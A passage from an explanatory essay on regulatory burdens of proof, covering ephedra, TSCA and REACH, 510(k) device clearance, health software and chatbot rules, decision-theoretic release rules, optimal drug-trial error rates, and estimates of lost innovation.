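Congress chose nearly the opposite arrangement for vitamins, herbs and other dietary supplements. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, companies need no approval before selling a supplement, and in many cases they need not notify the FDA. However, for some ingredients not marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994, the maker must send the FDA safety information at least 75 days before sale. To remove a supplement, the government must show that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury. *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code gives the United States the burden of proof "on each element".

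The first supplement the FDA banned was ephedra, a group of plants containing ephedrine and related stimulants. Companies sold it for weight loss and athletic performance. In 1997, after reports of serious injuries and several deaths, the FDA proposed a limit of less than 8 milligrams per serving and a warning against use for more than seven days. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed that there was cause for concern but criticised the FDA for basing the limits on adverse-event reports, which cannot by themselves show what caused an injury. The FDA withdrew the proposed limits in 2000 and kept collecting evidence.

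The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) describes 14,684 records of calls, held by one company, Metabolife, in which customers of a single product had reported at least one adverse event. The GAO identified 92 serious events among them, including heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Of the people seriously affected, more than a third of those whose age was recorded were under 30, and most of those whose dose was recorded had followed the label's instructions. Published studies showed that ephedra raised blood pressure and heart rate, while the best evidence of a benefit was for modest, short-term weight loss. The FDA concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits at every dose, and its ban took effect in April 2004.

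Nutraceutical, a manufacturer, challenged the ban, arguing that nobody had shown that 10 milligrams or less a day was dangerous. The company was partly right, since there were few controlled trials and the FDA had relied on an expert who estimated the effect of low doses from data on epinephrine, a related compound. But trials were scarce because the law did not require makers to run any, and the FDA thought it unethical to sponsor new ones when people had already died. A district court sided with the company in 2005, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2006, ruling that the FDA had met its burden of proof. *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, the Department of Justice's brief defending the ban before the Supreme Court, states that the FDA investigated for seven years and had about 19,000 adverse event reports in its files.

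Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market with far less evidence. The contrast is even sharper for ephedrine, because the law treats the synthetic version as a drug. In October 2001 the FDA seized $2.8 million worth of synthetic ephedrine products that their maker had labelled as supplements. Similar products made from the plant remained on sale for more than two years afterwards.

One argument for the 1994 law is that a drug-style rule might remove harmless products because nobody would test them. People have eaten many of these plants for a long time, and a company has little reason to pay for trials of a herb that it cannot patent. More than 13,000 of the comments sent to the FDA opposed a ban on ephedra and argued that further restrictions would infringe on personal choice. These arguments are more persuasive for a herbal tea than for a concentrated stimulant in a diet pill. The law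 also discourages companies from running trials, since the results could give the government evidence against them.

### Industrial chemicals

Regulators face the same choice with industrial chemicals, but on a larger scale and with tens of thousands of substances already in use. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let these stay on the market. The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, applies the rule "no data, no market" to both old and new substances. Congress reformed the American law in 2016.

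| | US law of 1976 | US law since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substances | Maker notifies the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before production and may start if the EPA does not act | Maker gives the same notice but must wait for the EPA's decision on risk | Company registers the substance, with safety data, before making or importing a tonne or more a year |
| Substances already in use | Stay on sale unless the EPA proves an unreasonable risk and chooses the least burdensome adequate remedy | Stay on sale while the EPA reviews them in order of priority; it judges risk without considering cost | Companies had to register them by deadlines between 2010 and 2018 |
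| Tests | EPA must first show a possible unreasonable risk, or large-scale production with substantial release or exposure | EPA can order tests that it needs for a review | Company supplies the data, with more required for larger quantities |

Under the 1976 rule on tests, the EPA often needed evidence of a possible risk before it could demand the tests that would produce such evidence. Companies had to submit any data they already held on a new substance but did not have to generate new data. The GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices companies filed for new substances included health or safety test data. About 62,000 substances were in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them and had restricted five.

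Even good evidence of harm was not always enough for the EPA to ban a substance. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. The 2016 reform removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. The EPA still has to prove the risk of an existing substance, but it can now start with more information.

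REACH has produced far more data. Companies had registered over 21,000 substances by the last deadline in 2018. But registration is a weaker safeguard than drug approval, because a company may sell a substance once its file is complete, even if nobody has judged it safe. The European Chemicals Agency originally had to examine only 5% of the files in detail. The European Commission raised the share to 20% in 2020 because so many files had gaps.

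The burden of proof under REACH also varies with the danger. For most registered substances, public authorities must show an unacceptable risk before they can impose a restriction. For some of the most hazardous, such as certain chemicals that cause cancer, the EU sets a date after which companies need permission for each use. An applicant must show that it can control the risk adequately or, if it can't, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This seems a sensible compromise, because every company provides basic information but only those selling the most hazardous substances have to justify their use.

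### Medical devices cleared by similarity

A maker can also meet its burden by showing that a product resembles one already on sale. Congress created this option for medical devices in 1976, when it required the FDA to review many of them before sale. A new high-risk device normally needs premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If they differ technically, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety.

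The 510(k) process, which clears a device based on its similarity to an older one (the predicate), saves much work when a company makes a small change to a familiar product, such as a new handle for a surgical instrument. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court cited an average of 20 hours for a 510(k) review, against 1,200 for premarket approval. But similarity is only as reassuring as the evidence that the predicate is safe, and the FDA had never reviewed the devices on sale before 1976. A device cleared by similarity can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a long series of small changes can add up to a very different product that nobody has tested in patients.

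Metal-on-metal hip implants reached patients in this way. An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a cup, and in these models both parts were metal. As they rubbed together, they released particles of cobalt and chromium, which could damage the surrounding muscle and bone. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, obtained 510(k) clearance for a model called the ASR XL without a clinical trial. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the model back through a chain of 95 devices spanning more than five decades. The chain included early metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed, but the law still allowed manufacturers to cite discontinued designs in support of new ones.

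DePuy recalled the ASR range in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. A related ASR product, which resurfaced the hip joint instead of replacing it, needed premarket approval in the United States, and the FDA refused it in 2009 after reviewing clinical data. The two products were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that requiring clinical evidence could have kept the ASR XL away from many American patients.

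A trial lasting only a year or two might still have missed the problem, because many of the implants failed later. The clearer mistake was to use the 510(k) route for a permanent implant when earlier implants of its type had a poor record. Congress had intended high-risk devices to move to premarket approval eventually, but the FDA did not require it for metal-on-metal hip replacements until 2016, forty years after the law passed.

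### Health software and the definition of a device

All these duties depend on how the law classifies a product, so changing a definition can shift the burden of proof without changing the safety standard. Congress did this for health software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of that software do not need FDA clearance for it.

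One exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide how to diagnose or treat patients. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, summarises the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
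3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Programs that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations or list treatment options can qualify. The last two conditions make the doctor the safeguard instead of the FDA. This works only if the doctor has the time and knowledge to check the program's recommendations.

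The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. The FDA relaxed this position on 6 January 2026. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device rules even though they apply. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute or explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. In practice, the developer makes that judgement first. The FDA could withdraw the concession without a new law, so a company that relies on it has less security than one whose product Congress has exempted.

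On the same day, the FDA revised its policy on low-risk "general wellness" products, such as fitness trackers. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the policy now extends to some products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation. Whether a product qualifies depends partly on the maker's claims, and Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to refer to general wellness, not specific diseases, in their labels and marketing. In July 2025 the FDA had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Under the new policy, a similar feature may need no review if the company presents it as a guide to wellness and meets the other conditions. An inaccurate reading could still mislead a user with high blood pressure, however the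 company describes the feature.

The FDA issued both documents without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

#### Consumer health chatbots

FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented the two documents as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger note that neither mentions AI specifically. The regulatory status of chatbots that answer consumers' health questions therefore has to be inferred from the general rules.

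The exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients does not qualify. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to software for patients or caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. That definition depends mainly on whether the maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that sells a chatbot to diagnose skin cancer is selling a device and will normally need the FDA's permission. A chatbot that encourages people to sleep more and exercise is probably a wellness product.

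General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. People ask them about chest pain and drug doses whether or not the maker advertises them for this. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records to its chatbot, and stated that the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can look beyond such a statement to other evidence of what a company intends, but it would have to establish that intent before the company had to prove anything about safety. Until then, much of the protection comes after the fact, through remedies such as lawsuits by injured users or FTC action. The FTC can challenge a misleading health claim as deceptive without proving injury, but if the company has misled nobody, the FTC would have to meet the unfairness test.

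## Deciding how much proof to require

A maker who has the burden of proof still needs to know how much evidence is enough. No test is perfect, so under any standard a regulator will sometimes approve a harmful product or reject a beneficial one. With a given test, the regulator can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) points out that an agency could avoid ever approving a harmful drug by rejecting every drug. Collecting more evidence reduces both mistakes, but people go without the product in the meantime.

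### Why false approvals are more visible

Officials could count the people who died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, but nobody can identify those who die because a useful drug arrives five years late, since they die of their disease, as they would have if the drug had never existed. A mistaken approval also tends to come to light because injuries accumulate once a product is on sale, while a product kept off the market produces no further evidence that it works.

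*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the FDA puts too much emphasis on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. The Cato Institute (2016), a US think tank that favours less regulation, adds that the press seldom covers a wrongly withheld drug and that companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA by complaining. The bias is plausible, but it does not prove that the standard for any particular drug is too strict. Showing that would require comparing the losses from wrongly approving the drug with the losses from wrongly withholding it.

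### A rule for releasing a product

Suppose a product is harmful with probability p. Releasing it brings a benefit B if it is good and a loss H if it is harmful. Both figures compare release with keeping the product off the market, so any harm that people suffer without it counts towards B. The expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pH, and a regulator who wants the best result on average should release the product when

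(1 − p)B > pH

This is the same as requiring p to be less than B/(B + H). If B is 100 and H is 300, release is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below 25%. A larger possible loss lowers that limit, but it reaches zero only if the loss is infinite or the benefit is zero.

A regulator could first require a test that catches 90% of harmful products but wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The test takes time, which reduces the benefit of a good product that passes from 100 to 90. If p is 0.2, good products that pass contribute 0.8 × 0.9 × 90 = 64.8, and harmful ones that pass subtract 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 6, so testing first is worth 58.8.

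| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | 20 | 92 |
| Test first and release if the product passes | 58.8 | 78.8 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The same test is well worth requiring when p is 20% but wasteful when p is 2%. Testing and not testing are equally good when p is about 6.6%. Above about 73%, testing is pointless too, and the regulator should refuse approval.

At p = 0.02, 20 of every 1,000 products are harmful and 980 are good. The test rejects 18 of the harmful products and 98 of the good ones. A product that fails is thus still about 84% likely to be good, and under the release rule it should still be sold. The test is not worth waiting for because its result should not change the decision.

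### Choosing when the probability is unknown

For a new technology, the regulator may know only that p is between 0.02 and 0.2. A Bayesian who considered every value in that range equally likely would use the average, 0.11. Testing is then worth 68.8 and immediate release 56, so the Bayesian would choose testing. Someone unwilling to assign such probabilities needs another method.

A regulator using maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Immediate release is worth 20 at worst, testing 58.8 and refusal 0, so the regulator chooses testing. A regulator using minimax regret works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice for the true value of p, then chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Immediate release falls short by at most 38.8 (if p is 0.2), testing by at most 13.2 (if p is 0.02) and refusal by at most 92 (if p is 0.02), so this regulator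 also chooses testing.

The two methods can give different answers. If the upper end of the range is 0.1 instead of 0.2, testing still has a better worst case than immediate release, 69.9 against 60. But the maximum regret of immediate release falls to 9.9, while that of testing stays at 13.2, so immediate release is the better choice under minimax regret. If the regulator knows nothing about p, and p could be anywhere from 0 to 1, it would refuse the product under maximin because both other options could end in a loss. Under minimax regret, it would still choose testing.

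Under maximin, only the worst case matters, however unlikely it is and however much the regulator gives up to avoid it. That is reasonable under conditions like Gardiner's, where the worst case is intolerable and the possible gain matters little. Otherwise, it can make evidence irrelevant. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that in a class of problems where even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better, a regulator using maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show.

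Minimax regret assumes that a lost benefit counts as much as an equal harm, which people who rank non-maleficence first would reject. Adding an option can also change the result, because the method compares every option with the best one available. Both methods depend heavily on the range. An official can often determine the result by choosing whether the upper end is 0.1 or 0.2, so the range needs as much scrutiny as a single estimate would.

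Minimax regret can also favour a partial release. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes that the FDA allow limited sales of a new drug while long trials continue, and allow more as the evidence improves. Suppose the example has no test and the regulator knows nothing about p. Selling to a quarter of the potential users limits the regret to 75 whether the product turns out good or harmful. Full release would lead to a regret of 300 if the product were harmful, and refusal would lead to a regret of 100 if it were good.

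### The value of waiting

Regulators sometimes learn more about a product without testing it, for instance because scientists elsewhere are already studying it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this situation for land that someone wants to develop. An owner who preserves a wilderness this year can still develop it next year, but nobody can restore it after development. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, if people expect to learn more about the consequences. This value exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

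In the example, let p be 0.2 and suppose that research will reveal within a year whether the product is harmful. Waiting costs a tenth of the benefit, as before. A regulator who waits but releases the product regardless of the findings gets 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, which is worse than the 20 from immediate release. A regulator who waits and releases the product only if it is harmless gets 0.8 × 90 = 72. The quasi-option value is the difference between 72 and 12, or 60, which equals the expected loss avoided by using the research.

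The case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. If the regulator could withdraw a harmful product after a year and most of the damage then healed, the loss would be 30 instead of 300, and immediate release would be worth 74, slightly more than waiting. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a chemical that stays in the environment for decades than for a faulty kettle that can be recalled.

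The source of the knowledge also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. This assumption often fails for consumer products. If a side effect is so rare that doctors can detect it only after a million people have used a drug, a regulator who waits to approve the drug will learn nothing about the side effect, and patients will go without the drug's benefits in the meantime.

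Precaution can itself be irreversible. The OECD observes that the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover, as when firms invest in specialised equipment that has no other use. A rule that forces factories to replace all their machinery is hard to undo if the suspected harm proves imaginary. When costs cannot be recovered, waiting before regulating also has some value, and the regulator has to compare those costs with the irreversible harm that waiting might allow.

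### Error rates in drug trials

Drug regulators have worked out this problem in the most detail. In a typical trial, one group of patients receives the new drug and the other receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Even if the new drug does nothing, the first group may do better by chance. By custom, regulators accept a 2.5% probability that a useless drug will pass. Companies then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug a good chance of passing, often 80% or 90%. Where the FDA asks for two successful trials, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both.

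Here a false approval means approving an ineffective drug, which still exposes patients to side effects. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* observes that researchers who accept the customary rates of 5% for false positives and 20% for false negatives are in effect treating a false positive as four times as serious as a false negative.

Regulators can also make this judgement explicit. In the 1960s, the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the two error rates that minimise their weighted sum. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, illustrates this with a trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome that has 64 patients in each group. If a false approval is considered three times as serious as a false rejection, the best rates are about 3.6% for false approvals and 15.3% for false rejections. Under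 Grieve's formula, choosing the customary 2.5% rate of false approvals and an 80% chance of detecting an effective drug implies that a false approval is a little under five times as serious as a false rejection.

#### Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat's analysis

Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the weights. They later published a revised version with Leah Isakov. Their model includes four losses, all of them to patients' health and none of them financial:

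1. After a false approval, patients suffer the side effects of a useless drug.
2. After a false rejection, patients go without an effective drug.
3. During the trial of a useless drug, the patients who receive it suffer its side effects.
4. During the trial of an effective drug, everyone else with the disease has to wait for it, and a larger trial means a longer wait.

If the drug is equally likely to be effective or useless, the expected loss is proportional to

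c₁Nα + c₂Nβ + c₁n + γc₂Nn

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number of patients in each group of the trial. The rates of false approval and false rejection are α and β, and the corresponding losses per patient are c₁ and c₂. The last term represents the delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so a trial with 1,000 patients per group adds a loss equal to 4% of the total loss from rejecting an effective drug. They then found the combination of trial size and false approval rate that minimizes the expected loss.

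They measured c₂ by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. For c₁ they used 0.07, the corresponding figure for the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. They calculated results for 25 leading causes of early death, including these:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Optimal false approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
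| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.06 | 1.47% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.35% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.12% |

The customary 2.5% is stricter than the optimum for 20 of the 25 diseases, most of all for pancreatic cancer, where the optimum is 27.9%. It is too lax for the last five in the table. These are common, and patients live with them for a long time on average, so a useless drug could expose millions of people to side effects for a fairly small possible gain. In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give optimum ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

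If half of the candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, a rate of 27.9% would mean that about 22% of the approved drugs doctors could prescribe were useless, compared with about 3% under the customary standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept this because they think missing an effective drug is far worse for these patients than trying an ineffective one.

### How far the results depend on the assumed losses

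Two of the model's assumptions raise the rate for pancreatic cancer. The model uses an average figure for side effects across all medical treatment, but many cancer drugs are more toxic. It also sets the loss from rejecting an effective drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would cure it, although a drug that gives patients a few more months does much less.

Only the ratio of the two losses, adjusted for the odds that the drug works, matters in the model, so other assumptions are easy to test. The first two results below come from Montazerhodjat and Lo, and the rest are recalculations using their formulas for a disease as common as pancreatic cancer.

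| Ratio of the loss from false rejection to the loss from false approval | An assumption that would produce it | Optimal false approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 | The drug has a 60% chance of working | 51.2% |
| About 10 | The original assumptions | 27.9% |
| 5 | Side effects are twice as bad | About 13% |
| 2 | An effective drug relieves a fifth of the burden | About 6% |
| 1 | An effective drug relieves a tenth of the burden | About 3.5% |
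| 0.5 | An effective drug relieves a tenth of the burden, and side effects are twice as bad | About 2.5% |

The exact figure of 27.9% is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the result is more reliable, because the customary standard becomes optimal only when a false approval does about twice as much harm as a false rejection. That could be true of a toxic drug that prolongs life by a few weeks, but it is implausible for a drug that might save many patients from an early death.

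For breast cancer, it is uncertain even whether to tighten or loosen the standard. The 2015 paper's optimum is 1.35%. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent*, Lo, Montazerhodjat and others recommended 17.6% in a 2017 analysis, and three UCLA researchers recommended 4.6% based on a rival model. Much of the gap between the first two figures probably arises because the 2017 analysis considered patients whose cancer had already spread, while the 2015 paper averaged over everyone with the disease. The UCLA model accounts for better drugs eventually replacing ineffective ones, which reduces the loss from either mistake.

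The UCLA researchers' results also changed. Their working paper recommended 6.3% for HIV drugs and 2.3% for drugs against high blood pressure. The published version, *Flexible Drug Approval Policies* (Bravo, Corcoran and Long, 2022), recommends a stricter policy than the FDA's existing one for HIV and a more lenient one for high blood pressure. The researchers also find that if a looser standard leads companies to submit more drugs, the best standard for breast cancer and high blood pressure becomes modestly stricter.

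These models support varying the standard of proof with the severity of the disease and the available alternatives, but not yet setting a specific number for each disease.

### Objections to comparing losses

One objection is that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that small benefits to many patients may have to be weighed against devastating harm to a few. The objection is weaker for cancer drugs, because the patients who bear the risk could also benefit. It is stronger for a product like virginiamycin, which benefited farmers and meat buyers but endangered hospital patients who might have been neither.

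A regulator can respond by giving extra weight to losses among people who receive no benefit. If the loss of 300 in the earlier example counts double, testing becomes better than immediate release once p exceeds about 3.4%, instead of 6.6%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also suggest an advisory board on which patients would help estimate the losses, while the FDA would make the final decision. Neither measure will satisfy someone who believes that people have a right not to be exposed to serious danger for others' convenience. On that view, no weight is high enough, and the law must separately limit the risk to any one person.

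Another objection is that the numbers may be invented. Drug regulators have statistics on deaths and disability, but nobody has comparable figures for a kind of product that has never been on sale. A precise answer based on a guess can look more reliable than it is, and a company or official with an interest in the outcome can adjust the guess until the answer suits them.

The usual reply is that a fixed standard also contains numbers, which nobody has to defend. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from the customary 2.5% to find a disease for which it would be optimal. Depending on the size of the trial, the disease would have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and affect only about 15,000 to 25,000 Americans. Few people would choose a rare, mild disease as the model for all drug trials. This is a convincing criticism of the fixed standard, but it doesn't make the alternative numbers any more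 accurate. A fixed standard also has the advantage that a company cannot lobby to change it for one product.

Regulators can calculate where the decision changes instead of estimating every quantity exactly. In the example, testing is better than immediate release when p is above 17% if the possible loss is 100, or above 2% if it is 1,000. An official who is confident that p is at least 20% can require the test without settling which loss is correct. If the plausible values of p lie on both sides of the threshold, the official knows which further evidence would be most useful.

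The FDA has recently become somewhat more open to explicit assumptions of this kind. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the FDA's 2026 draft guidance would let some trials depart from the usual limit on false positives. The company would need the FDA's agreement and would have to show how the design performs under a comprehensive range of scenarios.

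## Estimating what protection costs in lost innovation

Rules that protect consumers can reduce innovation in three ways. They delay products that companies have already developed. They make other projects unprofitable, so that nobody develops them. They can also leave a market to large firms, because small firms may be unable to afford the tests and paperwork.

Delay is the easiest loss to measure, since applications and approvals have dates. Products that nobody developed leave no record, so researchers have to estimate how many would have appeared without the rule. They usually project an earlier trend, look at another country, or compare the products a rule covers with similar ones it does not. Any of these methods can give a wrong estimate if something else changed at the same time.

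### Delay to existing products

After the 1962 drug law ended automatic approval, American companies waited much longer for a decision. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, put the FDA's average approval time at 7 months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, though they describe the data as crude. Two of them had earlier found that companies were increasingly introducing American-discovered drugs first, or only, in Britain. By the mid-1970s, according to the Cato Institute, critics were blaming the FDA for a "drug lag".

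Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, compared review times for high-risk medical devices approved in the US from 1977 to 2007. After adjusting for differences between companies, medical specialties and years, she found that the first device in each FDA product category spent 7.2 months (about 34%) longer under review than the first rival that followed. Earlier research on drugs had found a slight advantage for the first product.

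Stern calculates that the extra wait adds about 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, because investors' money is tied up for longer. She also estimates a loss of about 8% of the device's lifetime revenue, but this figure is less reliable because it assumes that a typical device earns 38% of its lifetime profit in its first three years. The 38% comes from one company, Medtronic, and is the share of its 2013 revenue that came from products introduced in the previous three years.

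The delay seems to come from a device's FDA category being new, rather than from officials needing time to understand a new technology. Stern studied about 180 heart and blood vessel devices, some of which used familiar technology but belonged to a new FDA category. The first device in a new category was slow to be approved even when the FDA had already approved something very similar in another category. Being the first to use a technology added no clear delay of its own.

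Uncertainty about what an application should contain seems to matter more. After the FDA published guidance for four groups of these devices, applications for them took about six months less than applications for similar devices without guidance. Only 15 applications came after the guidance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a regulator may be able to shorten the wait by publishing clear criteria, without accepting weaker evidence.

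Stern's comparison shows the extra burden of going first, not the total burden of regulation, since the later devices also needed approval. It also does not show how much of the extra time was wasted, as some of it may have helped officials find dangerous faults.

### New drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of products lost to regulation comes from a 1973 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman on the 1962 drug law. Figures from the paper, reproduced in Stanford University teaching material, show that companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active compound nobody has sold before.

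Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast the following years, and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the new law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, reports his conclusion that the law imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

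The weak point is attributing the whole gap to the law. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. Safety tests had also become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted them anyway to protect their reputations.

Sales figures cast doubt on the FDA's initial argument that the decline was an illusion because the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, but those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for only 5.5%. Peltzman also examined experts' ratings and found that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after the law. The FDA's own review of pre-1962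 drugs put the share much higher, at about a third, perhaps partly because the review was not limited to new compounds.

To separate the law from the other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and the same alarm over thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The comparison uses the number of new chemical entities that each country's industry discovered and introduced for every million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation:

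| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen only as much as British productivity without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. More detailed calculations found that the law raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise. British productivity fell faster than American productivity after Britain tightened its rules in 1971, which is also consistent with this account.

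The British data include only two years before 1962, so the baseline is unreliable. Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet the American standard. Both facts would make the estimate too low. Any other change that affected only American companies would make it too high.

The 1962 law probably kept some useful drugs from reaching patients, though Peltzman seems to have overstated how many. If much of the rise in costs had other causes, the law cannot have caused the whole decline in new drugs.

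### Medical devices moved to a lighter class

Researchers can make a better comparison when a regulator changes the rules for some products but not for similar ones. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical devices that the FDA moved to a less strict class. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, Class II devices usually need only 510(k) clearance, and makers of most Class I devices only have to register their facilities.

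Rogers compared the reclassified devices with three other groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Before the changes, innovation had followed much the same trend in the reclassified devices as in the comparison groups.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rose by at least 140%, and by more than 300% in some comparisons | Rose by 62%, but the preferred comparison could not rule out chance |
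| New firms | Rose by 600%, measured by FDA submissions | Rose by 72%, measured by patents |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Fell by 32% |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |

Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. Before a move from Class III to Class II, a typical device type attracted about one new firm every ten years. The estimated fall in price depends on how researchers match devices to medical procedures. Rogers used a language model, but when he used matches made by professional medical coders, the estimated fall was only about 13%.

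Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after devices moved to Class I mainly to lawsuits. Makers could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance, which gave them more reason to prevent injuries. In support of this explanation, safety improved more at large firms, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy, and did not improve after a 2015 reclassification of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose.

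The evidence on safety is much weaker for moves from Class III to Class II, where innovation increased most. Rogers had only 12 such cases, too few to rule out a meaningful rise in injuries. A regulator who cites the growth in patents as a reason to relax clinical testing should also mention the possible rise in hospitalisations.

The FDA chose to reclassify devices it already considered relatively safe, so the results do not apply to products whose dangers are still unknown. Rogers estimates that serious injuries stop becoming relatively more common after a move from Class III to Class II once a device type is about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimated age is about 63. These ages come from straight lines fitted to scattered results and are too uncertain to write into a rule. Age is also a poor substitute for a good safety record, as the long history of metal-on-metal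 hips shows.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

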